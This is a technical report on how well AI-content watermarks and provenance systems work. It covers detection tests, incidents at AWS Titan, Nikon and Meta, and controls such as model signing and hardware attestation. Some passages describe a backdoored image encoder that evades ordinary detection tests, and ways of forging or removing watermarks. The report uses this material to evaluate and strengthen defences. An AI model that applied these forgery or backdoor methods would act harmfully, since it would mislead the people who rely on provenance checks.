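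The experiment assumes that a malicious supplier controls the encoder used for detection. That fits the greeting-card case if one firm supplies both the model and the detector, but fits less well if a newspaper checks pictures with an encoder from another source. Liu and colleagues used public models in place of a private one and did not test any deployed service. They showed that a set of known methods failed to detect the tampering, in tests mostly on one image model. A better method may exist, since they did not prove that the tampering is undetectable, as cryptographers have done for certain classifiers.

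### How well an intact text detector works

Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text without tampering with any component, so their results show what the public version can do when every component works. They used two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, a model wrote one answer with the watermark and one without it, using the same random seed. It then wrote a second unmarked answer from a different seed, which showed how much unmarked answers differ from each other. They repeated this for 364 programming problems, with ten samples per problem.

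The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of prose. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, changed by 0.3% on both models, and changing the seed on Llama had a larger effect. A language model acting as judge rated most pairs of answers as ties, with no clear preference overall. For code, 61.8% of Gemma's watermarked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of the unmarked ones, while Llama's pass rate was 3.1 points lower with the watermark. These results are good for users, but they also mean that nobody can tell from the quality of the text whether the watermarking software is running.

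The detector caught only 56% to 59% of watermarked prose passages at 400 tokens, with a false positive rate of 1%. On full-length prose, a randomly chosen watermarked text scored higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one 78% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Llama. For code, the figures were 55% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the misses on code were unavoidable. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so a detector could catch them only by also flagging the unwatermarked versions. Most programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

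Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, give a formula for how predictable text weakens the signal. It applies to a related watermark, Gumbel-max, in which the key assigns each candidate token a number between 0 and 1 and the software favours tokens with high numbers. The detector turns the number of each chosen token into a score and adds the scores up. Over *T* tokens, unmarked text scores *T* on average. For watermarked text, the expected total *S* satisfies

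E(S) ≥ T + (π²/6 − 1) · H,

where *H* is the entropy of the text, a measure of how much choice the model had. Suppose the model always has two equally likely next tokens. Each token then adds at least 0.45 to the average, so a 400-token passage scores about 579. A false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 448, so the detector would easily find the watermark. If only one token in ten offers that choice, as might happen in code, the formula gives about 418 and the detector would usually miss it. The passage might have to be about 2,800 tokens long before its average score reached the threshold. SynthID-Text calculates its scores differently, but it depends on the same freedom of choice.

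A detector can make better use of a weak signal. TextSeal, which Sander and colleagues developed at Meta, gives more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible options. It also searches for marked stretches within a document, because a score for the whole document can miss a marked paragraph pasted into a long human-written essay. In their tests, TextSeal still found such stretches when they were diluted tenfold with unmarked text, while whole-document scores failed. They also report stronger detection than SynthID-Text when the two watermarks allow the same variety of answers. Meta's researchers ran this comparison on their own watermark, so an independent test would carry more weight.

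None of these figures applies directly to Gemini or Claude. Nemecek and colleagues used English prompts, the default settings and the simple averaging detector. They do not know how strongly Anthropic applies its watermark, or whether its software leaves very predictable tokens unmarked. To repeat the experiment on Claude, researchers would need matched answers with and without the watermark, and a detector that returns scores. Only Anthropic can supply these. According to Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, most people still could not test text for Claude's watermark as of 20 November 2026.

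### Everyday changes to images, audio and video

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested which openly available soft-binding methods still work after ordinary file processing, in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. A soft binding links a file to metadata that has been stripped from it, and can be a watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a code computed from the content and looked up in a registry. It needs no embedder, but it works only for files that somebody has registered. The three researchers work for a company that develops provenance software, though the company did not make any of the methods they tested.

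Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 12 watermarking methods in 39 configurations on 85 images, 46 audio clips and 6 short videos, using 32 kinds of routine change. They measured the share of message bits that the detector read correctly, for which guessing would score about 50%. Of the 25 image configurations, 18 met the researchers' requirements for licensing, false positives and survival of a common level of JPEG compression. All 18 also withstood resizing, blur and changes in brightness.

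Cropping did much more damage. When a crop kept half of each side, and so a quarter of the picture, decoding was no more accurate than guessing for two of the main image watermarks, TrustMark and Video Seal. Two other watermarks held up better, with 83% of bits still correct for PixelSeal and 96% for WAM. TrustMark's bit accuracy had already dropped to about 60% when the crop kept 70% of each side.

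Other failures depended on small design choices. AudioSeal, a watermark for sound, comes in two versions that did equally well after MP3 compression. After recordings were reduced to telephone quality and converted back, the detector still read 99.9% of the standard version's bits correctly but did no better than chance on the streaming version. The streaming version puts most of its signal between about 4 and 6 kHz, and telephone-quality sound stops at 4 kHz. For video, PixelSeal and Video Seal at their default strength each fell below the required 95% on one of the six clips after ordinary compression. A stronger watermark did not always help, as Video Seal lost more bits at the highest strength tested than at a moderate one.

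A watermark can keep most of its bits and still fail to deliver the whole message. After JPEG compression, PixelSeal at its recommended strength kept 98.8% of its bits, but all 256 were correct in only 32% of images. Independent errors would have left about 5% of images fully correct, so the errors must cluster in some images. Checking an image against a candidate record is possible despite these errors, and every compressed image passed that test. Recovering the identifier from the image alone requires the full message or an error-correcting code.

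TrustMark's detector reports a watermark whenever its error-correcting code can repair the bits into a valid message, and bits from an unmarked image are sometimes close enough for this to happen. Depending on the version, between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images triggered the detector at least once in four checks, one on the unaltered image and three after ordinary changes. When Kazempourradi and colleagues instead compared the bits with the message they expected, none of those images matched. Both methods used the same network, so the false positives came from the rule for reading its output.

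Finding no false matches among 85 images proves little about rare errors, because the true rate could still be as high as 4.2%. Showing by observation alone that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,688 unmarked files with no false matches. For most image watermarks, the claim of a very low false positive rate therefore depends on the assumption that unmarked pictures produce bits like coin flips. The results support this assumption but cannot prove it.

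### Fingerprints and the order of operations

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 35 fingerprinting methods, using a registry of almost 99,000 product photographs for the image tests. They set the matching threshold so that about one in ten million comparisons between an unregistered picture and a registered one would produce a false match. The best method identified 75.5% of altered copies, but its developers had trained it on data that cannot be used commercially. The best method that a business could use identified 65%, and the one based on ISCC, an open international standard, identified 43%. Most methods failed on screenshots and on pictures placed inside other pictures, and most audio fingerprints failed after small changes of pitch or speed.

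False matches also become more frequent as the registry grows. At a rate of one false match in ten million comparisons, looking up an unregistered picture in a registry of ten million files would produce one false match on average. Keeping this to one in a hundred lookups would require a rate a hundred times lower, which is beyond what the benchmark could measure. The video results were even less certain. The researchers aimed for false matches on 1% of unregistered clips but got between 3.2% and 6.8% on new clips.

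C2PA allows a service to use a watermark and a fingerprint together. The next table shows how often each worked on the same altered copies. The last column shows what their combined rate would be if the two failed independently.

| Content and methods | Watermark | Fingerprint | Either one | Either, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: TrustMark and DINOv2 | 62% | 61% | 69% | 85% |
| Audio: AudioSeal and Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 71% | 75% |
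| Video: Video Seal and ISCC | 92% | 62% | 92% | 97% |

In the image tests, the second method did not reliably cover the gaps in the first, because large crops, screenshots and strong rotations tended to defeat both at once. The video figures are not directly comparable with the others, because the video watermark only had to match an expected message, not identify the file by itself.

In the benchmark, adding a watermark changed the ISCC fingerprint of 62% of images so much that it no longer matched the original. If a service registers the fingerprint before adding the watermark, its own published images may not match its registry. In the tests, this order cut the share of altered copies that ISCC could identify from 47% to 19%, even though both components worked as designed.

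The other fault appeared when the researchers ran the same video detector on two types of computer. In 2 of 13 files, one or two message bits came out differently. The difference came from the software that converts video colours before detection, while the neural network behaved the same on both machines. A few bits would rarely change a result, but anyone who compares two detectors to look for tampering has to rule out harmless differences like this first.

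The benchmark's watermark tests covered only routine processing, not deliberate attacks. Its fingerprint tests did include deliberate attacks, which defeated every learned image fingerprint. Some attacks could also link an unrelated picture to someone else's record. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore advise services to treat a match as a pointer to a possible record, never as proof that a file is authentic.

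### Why a good result in one test does not carry over

PRCMark's results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 varied widely between tests. With the tampered encoder in place, the detector recognised every ordinary marked picture and flagged no unmarked ones, but it missed every chosen image. A smaller test used 100 pictures that nobody had altered to exploit the backdoor. All of them were still detectable after being posted on X and downloaded again, but only 2% were after a crop that kept 98% of the picture, and 20% after a one-degree rotation.

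An ordinary detection test measures average performance on typical pictures. A larger sample of such pictures would not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoor affects pictures that the tester has no reason to include. Even if the encoder is intact, a watermark can fail because its design cannot withstand cropping. Tests with everyday edits reveal that weakness, but they do not show how well the watermark would withstand a deliberate attack.

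A weak detector also makes faults in other components harder to notice. Suppose a software error causes the app maker's embedder to skip one picture in ten. With a detector that normally catches nearly every marked picture, a check of 30 pictures would show at least one miss about 96% of the time. If the same error affected a text service whose detector normally catches 58% of marked passages, the detection rate would fall only to about 52%, and the operator would need to check roughly 600 passages for an 80% chance of telling the drop from random variation. On computer code, where the detector does little better than guessing, the operator might never notice the error.

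## Incidents, operators' accounts and audits of systems in use

In three cases between 2024 and 2026, outsiders found serious failures in marking systems that were already on the market. Two security researchers forged and removed Amazon's image watermark, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign a picture it had never taken, and Reuters found that Meta's detector missed many cropped pictures. The flaws came from the way the systems normally worked, not from stolen keys or planted backdoors, so a check for tampering would have found nothing wrong.

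### Amazon's Titan watermark

Titan Image Generator is an image model that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers to other companies. AWS puts an invisible watermark in every picture the model generates or edits, and also uses signed metadata. AWS provided a public detector that either found no watermark or reported one with low, medium or high confidence.

Wickens and Schulz (2024), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, reported in *Attack on AWS Bedrock's 'Titan'* that Titan's image watermark could be forged or removed. They could add the watermark to an ordinary photograph, which the detector then attributed to Titan with high confidence. They could also remove it from a picture that Titan had made. Neither change was visible. They tested the first version of Titan, but the second had the same flaw. However, a watermark taken from one picture worked on another only if the two were suitably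 matched.

The fault was in the embedding stage. Titan can edit pictures that customers upload, and the way AWS watermarked those edited pictures revealed too much about the watermark. An ordinary detection test would not have found the fault, because the embedder marked pictures as intended and the detector recognised them. Finding it required asking what a customer could learn by using the service normally.

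Wickens and Schulz reported the flaw to AWS privately. On 13 September 2024, AWS changed its code so that the watermark covers only the parts of a picture that Titan has altered, and they published their findings five weeks later. Customers did not have to act, because AWS ran the software on its own servers. The greeting-card app maker runs its supplier's embedder itself, so it would have had to hear about such a flaw and install an update. The repair applies only to pictures marked after the change. In its statement, AWS did not say whether the detector would still accept any watermarks forged earlier.

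Wickens and Schulz reported no misuse of the flaw by others, but misuse would have been hard to notice because the detector gave a successful forgery the same "high" rating as a genuine watermark. AWS would have needed further evidence to tell them apart, such as a record of every picture Titan had produced.

Wickens and Schulz were most concerned that someone could watermark a real photograph of a tragedy, and AWS's own detector would then support the claim that the event never happened. They also warned that removing the watermark would let people verify a generated picture as real. That warning is overstated, because a negative result means only that the detector found no Titan watermark, and pictures from every other generator lack one too.

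### A Nikon camera that signed an AI-generated picture

Nikon (2025) added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025. Owners could apply for a digital certificate and load it onto the camera, which would attach signed metadata to each photograph. Nikon aimed the service mainly at news organisations and other users who need to prove where a picture came from.

About a week later, Adam Horshack, who owned one of these cameras, found that one of its shooting modes could import image data from elsewhere and that the camera would sign the result. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service (PetaPixel, *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*, 2025). Horshack's first example came from a camera without a certificate, but within weeks he also got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated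 picture of a pug flying an airliner. This is worse than an unmarked fake because the file carried apparently sound evidence that it was a photograph.

Nikon controlled only some of the steps in the repair. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud service. Later in September, Nikon told registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email, which says that the credentials on pictures signed with those certificates "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Early users therefore lost proof of provenance for their genuine photographs too.

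Even after that, online checking tools accepted Horshack's pictures because, by default, the software did not check whether a certificate had been withdrawn. When Horshack turned this check on, his pictures correctly failed. Nikon could not change the default because other developers maintain the tools, so Horshack asked the maintainers of one of them, c2patool, to change it. In his view, Nikon had done everything it could.

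What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* describes a later update, version 2.01, which Nikon released in 2026. The article lists fixes to exposure, autofocus and continuous shooting but does not mention signing. Manufacturers do not always announce security fixes, so the omission does not show whether Nikon has fixed the flaw.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the signing key leaked or that the cryptography failed. The camera signed a false statement, and the signature protected that statement from alteration. AWS could fix Titan with one change to its own code, but Nikon also depended on camera owners and the developers of verification tools. Revoking its certificates had little effect until those tools checked for revocation.

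### Meta's detector and cropped pictures

In summer 2026, Meta opened a public detector for content made with its own tools, including a new image model called Muse Image. The detector looks for an invisible watermark called Content Seal. Reuters tested the detector in July with 40 Muse Image pictures, as GDN Online reported. It recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 (55%) after Reuters cropped the pictures to between about a third and a half of their original size.

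With a sample this small, the true miss rate for similar crops could be from about 40% to 69%. Even 40% is poor for such a common edit, and Meta had stated on its website that the tool could identify cropped pictures. Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal, according to EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union. The benchmark of freely available watermarks described earlier also found that cropping did far more damage than most everyday edits.

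Reuters could not tell from outside which component was responsible. The cause matters because Meta's loosening an overly strict threshold could help with pictures already in circulation, whereas a better embedder would help only with new ones.

The OECD's public database of AI incidents includes an entry, *Meta's AI Image Detector Fails to Identify Cropped AI-Generated Images* (2026), that describes a malfunction but no actual harm. Harm from a missed watermark is difficult to record because the mistake may never be discovered, for example if a newspaper accepts a cropped fake because the detector found nothing.

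All three discoveries were possible because AWS and Meta let outsiders use their detectors and anyone could buy the Nikon camera. An operator that keeps its detector private will probably have fewer published failures, whether or not the detector is more reliable.

### What Google discloses about SynthID

Google DeepMind introduced SynthID in August 2023 as a trial for a small group of cloud customers and extended it to text and video in May 2024, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*. Google's later figures suggest very rapid growth. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* puts the total at over 20 billion pieces of content. By spring 2026, Google reported more than 100 billion AI images and videos from its tools, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). These totals count different things, so they do not give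 an exact growth rate.

Companies other than Google now use SynthID. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI adopted it in May 2026 and that Google also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia as partners. Sharing a method means each company doesn't have to design its own, but a flaw in that method could affect all of them. Gowal and colleagues warn that if a company releases several similar versions of a watermark, attackers who study the most open version may learn how to defeat the others.

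Their paper also sets out the attacks Google prepared for. The attackers want to remove or forge a watermark, and to do so they may try to copy the networks, extract secret keys or alter the hidden message. Some can only use the public service, while others have the model files, the keys, or copies of a picture with and without its watermark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible. Their main goal is to make large-scale attacks through the public service too expensive. They do not list attackers who alter Google's own embedder or detector.

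One of their defences addresses a weakness like Titan's. Google trained the embedder to make each watermark depend on the picture, so a watermark copied from one picture is unlikely to work on another. An operator can also limit how often each user queries the detector. Gowal and colleagues also explored keeping fingerprints of generated pictures, so a forger would need both a valid watermark and a picture that matches the records. Storage costs and the growing risk of false matches might lead an operator to keep those records only for a limited time.

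Google tested these defences itself, choosing attacks stronger than it expected to face. However, its published detection results cover only how the partner version handles everyday changes to watermarked content. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Google's own account of how well the deployed system resists attack.

In April 2026, a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's SynthID and to be able to remove or insert its watermark. Google denied this. Weatherbed, in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, answered, "Kind of, but not really." A neutral tester could help resolve the dispute by supplying new pictures and counting the detector's errors.

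### How a score becomes a verdict

Gowal and colleagues explain how a detector can turn its score into a decision without assuming that unmarked pictures produce bits like coin flips. The operator keeps a calibration set of *n* unmarked pictures and compares the score of each new picture with theirs:

p = (1 + number of calibration pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The detector reports a watermark when *p* is no higher than the false positive rate the operator has chosen. With 9,999 calibration pictures and a rate of 0.1%, it flags a picture if at most nine of them score at least as high. A second set, of watermarked pictures, lets the detector abstain when a picture does not clearly belong to either group. If the kinds of pictures in circulation change, the operator can update both sets without retraining the neural network.

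The detector also depends on the calibration set being intact. Suppose 20 watermarked pictures are accidentally included among the 9,999 unmarked ones, perhaps because staff collected the set from the web. A new marked picture is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in a ranking with those 20. In 11 of those places, at least ten of the stray pictures score higher, and the detector reports no watermark. It would therefore miss about 52% of marked pictures even though nobody had changed the network. Testing the detector on a fresh batch of marked pictures would quickly expose an error that large, but only if somebody ran the test after each update.

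### Which detectors outsiders can use

Several operators have made detectors available since 2025. EBU Spotlight describes the ones from Google, OpenAI, Meta and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Anthropic has one tool for files and another for text.

| Operator | What it checks | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, audio and video from Google's tools | Anyone, through the Gemini app |
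| OpenAI | Images and audio from OpenAI's tools | Anyone |
| Meta | Images, audio and video from Meta's tools | Anyone, as a preview |
| ByteDance | Images and video from ByteDance's tools | Anyone, as a preview |
| Anthropic (files) | Signed metadata from Claude | Anyone |
| Anthropic (text) | Claude's text watermark | Organisations that Anthropic approves |

Each detector covers only its own company's content, even though OpenAI and Google both use SynthID. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin has to try the detectors one by one. Even if four detectors find nothing, the picture may have come from another generator or lost its watermark.

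In the Gemini app, Google combines the watermark check with the language model's own reasoning about the picture. If the app replies that an image looks AI-generated, the user may not know whether the detector found a watermark or the model judged by appearance, which is much less reliable. The app can be precise about other content, and PPC Land describes a case in which it could report a watermark in a video's sound between the tenth and twentieth seconds and none in the pictures.

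Public evidence about SynthID in everyday use consists mostly of individual cases. In July 2026, it helped expose a hoax image of the American senator Mitch McConnell. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark had survived screenshots and sharing on several platforms. EBU Spotlight found that SynthID missed a Google AI image that someone had photographed on a screen. These cases show that the detector can succeed or fail after an image has been copied, but they don't show how often each happens.

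### What Anthropic discloses about Claude's text watermark

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit watermarking to one region. Its support page now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before August.

In the August announcement, Anthropic promised a detection interface "soon" but was still working out the details. By December it had opened a private preview, which organisations can apply to join through a form. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is open to everyone and runs on the user's own device, but it reads only the signed metadata in files, so it cannot check pasted text.

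Anthropic also warns that a positive result does not establish authorship. If Claude translates an essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark even though a person wrote the original. If Claude only corrects the punctuation, the changes may be too few to detect. A teacher could therefore wrongly accuse a student even when the detector works correctly. Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody outside Anthropic knows how often its detector flags human writing that Claude has edited. The usual false positive rate does not measure this, because it describes text with no watermark.

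Anthropic says that its watermark "isn't applied" to computer code where only one output would be correct. This could mean that the method has no effect when the model has no choice, or that the software switches it off below some threshold. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no operator discloses whether it uses such a threshold, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out how much of Claude's output is unmarked.

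They also sort the public claims about text watermarks by the evidence needed to settle them. The table applies their findings to four of Anthropic's claims.

| Anthropic's claim | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| The watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | Inspections of Claude's own output support this |
| It has no practical effect on quality | Tests of the public method found no measurable effect on prose and at most a small one on code; nobody outside has tested Claude |
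| It survives light editing but not a complete rewrite | Research on similar watermarks agrees; Claude's own threshold is unknown |
| It does not identify users | Only an audit of Anthropic's keys could confirm this |

Anyone can easily check a text for hidden characters by examining it character by character. In 2025, people found invisible characters in text from ChatGPT, and OpenAI said they were a by-product of training. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether watermarking affects the quality of a text. Google compared nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no difference in user ratings. But Google ran the test itself and published only overall results, and the test did not involve Claude.

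Claims made against operators also need evidence. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, more than 10,000 people had bookmarked a tool on GitHub that supposedly removed the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that it worked, and without a publicly available detector, users had no direct way to check whether it did.

### Whether platforms show the marks

Most people will never upload a picture to a detector, so they rely on the labels that platforms display. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested these labels in October 2025 and again in March 2026. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that in the second round, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models, but many platforms still had significant gaps. Both rounds took place before the European marking rules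 began to apply in August 2026.

The OpenAI results show that the whole process can work, from marking a file to displaying a label. A missing label is harder to interpret because the generator may have left the file unmarked, the platform may have stripped the metadata during upload, its software may have failed to read the mark, or it may have read the mark and displayed nothing. If each of the four steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, readers would see a label on only about 66% of posts.

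An auditor can narrow down why a platform shows no label by checking the file for a watermark before uploading it and again after downloading it. If the watermark is present both times, the fault probably lies in how the platform reads watermarks or displays labels. If it is present only before the upload, the platform's processing probably removed it, but only the platform's own records would show whether the platform read it first.

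The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, criticized Meta's labels after examining a single case. Its *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) calls on Meta to show users details about the origin of media on a large scale, invest in stronger detection, improve its labels and adopt separate rules on AI-generated content. A review of one case cannot measure how often labels are missing, but it can examine a platform's policies, which a test with sample pictures leaves out.

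Audits with sample pictures are best at finding faults that affect a large share of ordinary content. Suppose one of an app maker's servers skips the embedder and handles one picture in 200. An auditor who generates 40 pictures, as Reuters did, has an 18% chance of getting at least one unmarked picture. With 600 pictures, the chance rises to 95%. Even that sample would probably miss a backdoor like the one in the tampered image encoder.

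An audit in March gives no information about a component that somebody replaces in April. If the original version is back in place before the next audit, those tests will look normal too. To discover the change, an investigator would need the operator's records of which version of each component was running and when.

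## Technical controls for model files, keys and detectors

Software engineers have standard ways to record where a component came from and which version a server is running. Several of these now work for AI models, but each establishes only one narrow fact, and none shows that a component works correctly. The image encoder is a hard case because a tampered one can pass ordinary detection tests. Suppose the greeting-card app uses a starting-noise watermark, whose detector needs the encoder, and the firm that makes the image model also supplies the encoder.

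### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash, and changing any value in the encoder produces a completely different one. Finding another file with a given hash by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which no computer can make. The app maker can therefore confirm that a very large download matches the original by comparing their hashes, each written as 64 hexadecimal characters.

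The comparison is reliable only if the reference hash is authentic. If the hash is on the same web page as the file, an intruder who can replace one can replace the other. A digital signature removes this weakness, because the model firm signs the hash with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) offers a free tool for signing models of any size or format. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025), and OpenSSF presented the underlying specification that June. The tool hashes every file in the model and lists each file's location and hash (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). The model firm then signs the list.

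The firm can sign with its own key or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an existing login, such as a company account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that to check a Sigstore signature, the app maker has to specify whose identity it expects and which login provider confirms that identity. Without this step, an attacker could pass the check with a valid signature under their own name. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, where the model firm can look for any made in its name without permission.

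The signed list should cover every file, not just the neural networks. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) describes research in which a small change to a configuration file altered a language model's output without changing the network. Configuration files can also hold the sampling settings that some text watermarks depend on.

Holmes, who works for a security consultancy, considers the signing tools ready for production and sees patchy adoption as the remaining problem. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the OpenSSF tool, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard, but the package listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labels the software "alpha", an early stage of development. The app maker also depends on publishers to sign their models. Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, hosts nearly three million public model repositories.

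If the model firm signs its release and an intruder later replaces the encoder on the download site, the new file will have a different hash and the signature check will fail. Holmes describes a tool that then stops the model from starting on servers managed with Kubernetes.

Suppose instead that a dishonest employee tampered with the encoder in February. The firm unknowingly signs the tampered file, and every later check confirms that it is the file the firm released. The controls even help keep the tampered encoder in use, because the check would reject a clean one that the app maker obtained elsewhere.

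Signature checks also fail after harmless changes. If the app maker converts the model to lower-precision numbers so that it runs on cheaper machines, the converted files have new hashes and the original signature no longer covers them. The app maker can sign the new version, but anyone who relies on the new signature has to trust the conversion as well as the original model.

### Build records and inventories

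A build record shows which program produced a file, from what inputs and on which system, so it can expose some tampering that happens before the file is first signed. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF framework, defines three levels for such records. Level 1 requires a record to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the people who write the build instructions.

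If the employee swapped the encoder by hand after training, the new encoder's hash would not match the one in the build record. If the employee changed the training program instead, the record would accurately list the altered program, and someone would have to spot the change by reading the program. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues studied are even harder to catch, because the only tampering is in the random numbers.

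An auditor can sometimes check ordinary software by repeating the build and comparing hashes. This rarely works for a large neural network. Training is expensive, and graphics processors may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the last digits of the result. Two training runs can therefore produce files with different hashes even if nobody tampered with either one.

An inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists the parts of a product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for AI models and datasets as well as software. If researchers found a flaw like the one in Amazon's Titan watermark, the app maker could search its inventory for the affected version. The inventory must cover more than the neural networks, since Kazempourradi and colleagues traced different detector results on two computers to the software that converts video colours.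 Its accuracy also depends on the people who write it. For a detector that runs on the watermark supplier's servers, the app maker can list little more than the service's name and whatever version the supplier reports.

The developer ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that model signatures, build records and inventories can all use the same format for signed statements, which would let the app maker check them together. The OpenSSF tool did not yet do all of this when the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published *signing ml artifacts*, which lists signed build records as a feature for future releases.

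### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation addresses the risk that a server runs something other than the files its operator checked. A processor that supports attestation hashes software as it loads and signs the result with a key that outsiders cannot extract from the chip. An older C2PA document describes a version in which the device signs these hashes together with application data, such as the hash of a C2PA claim.

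The watermark supplier could use attestation in its detector service. When the app maker sends a card, the server would return its verdict along with signed hashes of the detector software, the image encoder, the detection threshold and the calibration pictures. The app maker would compare these with the hashes of the version an auditor had approved. If the supplier replaced the encoder after one audit and restored the original before the next, the hashes returned in that period would not match the approved ones.

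Attestation works only if the measurement covers everything that affects the result. If the chip measures the main program, but that program loads an encoder from disk without checking it, a replaced encoder would go unnoticed. Attestation also identifies software but does not measure its quality, so it would correctly report that a server is running the encoder from the February case.

| Control | What it shows | Encoder replaced after signing | Encoder tampered with before signing |
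|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches a reference copy | Detected | Not detected |
| Signature | Who approved the file | Detected | Not detected |
| Build record | How somebody produced the file | Detected | Detected only if the record shows the tampering |
| Inventory | Which components the product contains | Detected only if it lists hashes | Not detected |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a server loaded | Detected if it covers the encoder | Not detected |

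Tampering that leaves no trace in the build record can be detected only from the encoder's behaviour, for instance when an auditor compares its results with those of a different encoder.

### Protecting the keys

Anyone who steals the model firm's signing key could make a tampered encoder pass the signature check. The usual protection is a hardware security module, a device that creates signatures internally and never releases the key. This protects the key from theft, but an intruder who controls the connected server can still ask the device to sign files. The firm therefore needs to record every signature request and limit who can make one.

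Dividing responsibilities reduces the risk from staff. The engineer who prepares an encoder should not be able to approve and sign it alone. In the February case, a second person might have caught the swap by comparing the encoder with the training system's output. The watermark supplier can likewise require two people to approve a new detector threshold.

Watermark keys are harder to protect in hardware because the software uses them constantly. A text watermark like SynthID-Text needs a new seed for every token, so a 400-token answer needs about 400 seeds. Fetching each seed from a separate device would slow the model down. For images, Gowal and colleagues aim for watermarking to add less than 10% to generation time. Their embedder and detector are also secret, but both are neural networks, which hardware security modules are not built to run.

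One compromise is to keep a master key in the hardware module and use it to derive temporary keys for the servers. The module would release a temporary key only to a server whose attestation shows that it is running approved software. A thief who broke into one server would get its temporary key but could not work out the master key. Gowal and colleagues suggest another way to limit exposure, which is to give trusted customers the embedder but not the detector.

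### Why old content needs old keys

Organisations replace keys regularly so that a stolen one is useful for only a limited time. This is fairly easy with signed metadata, because each file contains the certificate needed to check its signature. It is harder with watermarks, because a picture that has lost its metadata has no label identifying the key the embedder used. The detector may then have to try every key the supplier has ever used.

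Each extra key gives an unmarked picture another chance to trigger a false flag. If the false positive rate is α for one key and the results for different keys are independent, the overall rate for *K* keys is

1 − (1 − α)ᴷ.

If the supplier changes its key every month for three years, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per key gives an overall rate of about 3.5% across the 36 keys. In the earlier example of a platform that checks a million pictures, 10,000 of them watermarked, false flags would rise from 990 to about 35,000. To bring the overall rate back to 0.1%, the supplier would have to lower the rate per key to about 0.003%, and the stricter threshold would miss more genuine watermarks. Changing the key once a year would keep the overall rate at 0.3%, but a thief could forge a whole year's watermarks with one stolen key.

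SynthID-Image avoids part of this problem because Google separates detecting a watermark from reading its message. An operator with this design could change the secrets that protect the message and still use a single test for the watermark's presence. But the operator would then have to keep the network that runs the test secret for years.

A leaked key causes trouble even after the supplier stops using it. If the key leaks in June, the detector still has to recognise genuine cards from May, but it cannot distinguish them from forgeries made in July. Writing the date into the watermark would not help, because a thief with the key could write any date. The supplier must either keep accepting the old key and risk accepting forgeries, or reject it and stop recognising every genuine card marked with it. If the supplier had stored fingerprints of the cards it marked, they would help distinguish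 genuine cards from forgeries.

### Securing the detector

A correct detection result can still mislead people if somebody alters it or attaches it to the wrong picture. An encrypted connection protects the result on its way to a newspaper, but if the newspaper forwards a screenshot, the recipients cannot tell whether it is genuine. The supplier can solve this by signing each result together with the picture's hash, the time, the detector version and the threshold. The signature proves that the supplier gave that result for that exact file, although the result may still be wrong.

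Limiting the number of queries makes it harder to learn the detector's secrets through repeated testing. But Gowal and colleagues expect detection to run far more often than embedding, because social networks, search engines and developers collecting training data may check most of the content shared online. A limit low enough to stop an attacker would also stop a large platform. The supplier could set a high limit for platforms under contract and a low one for the public, but an attacker could get around the public limit by opening many accounts.

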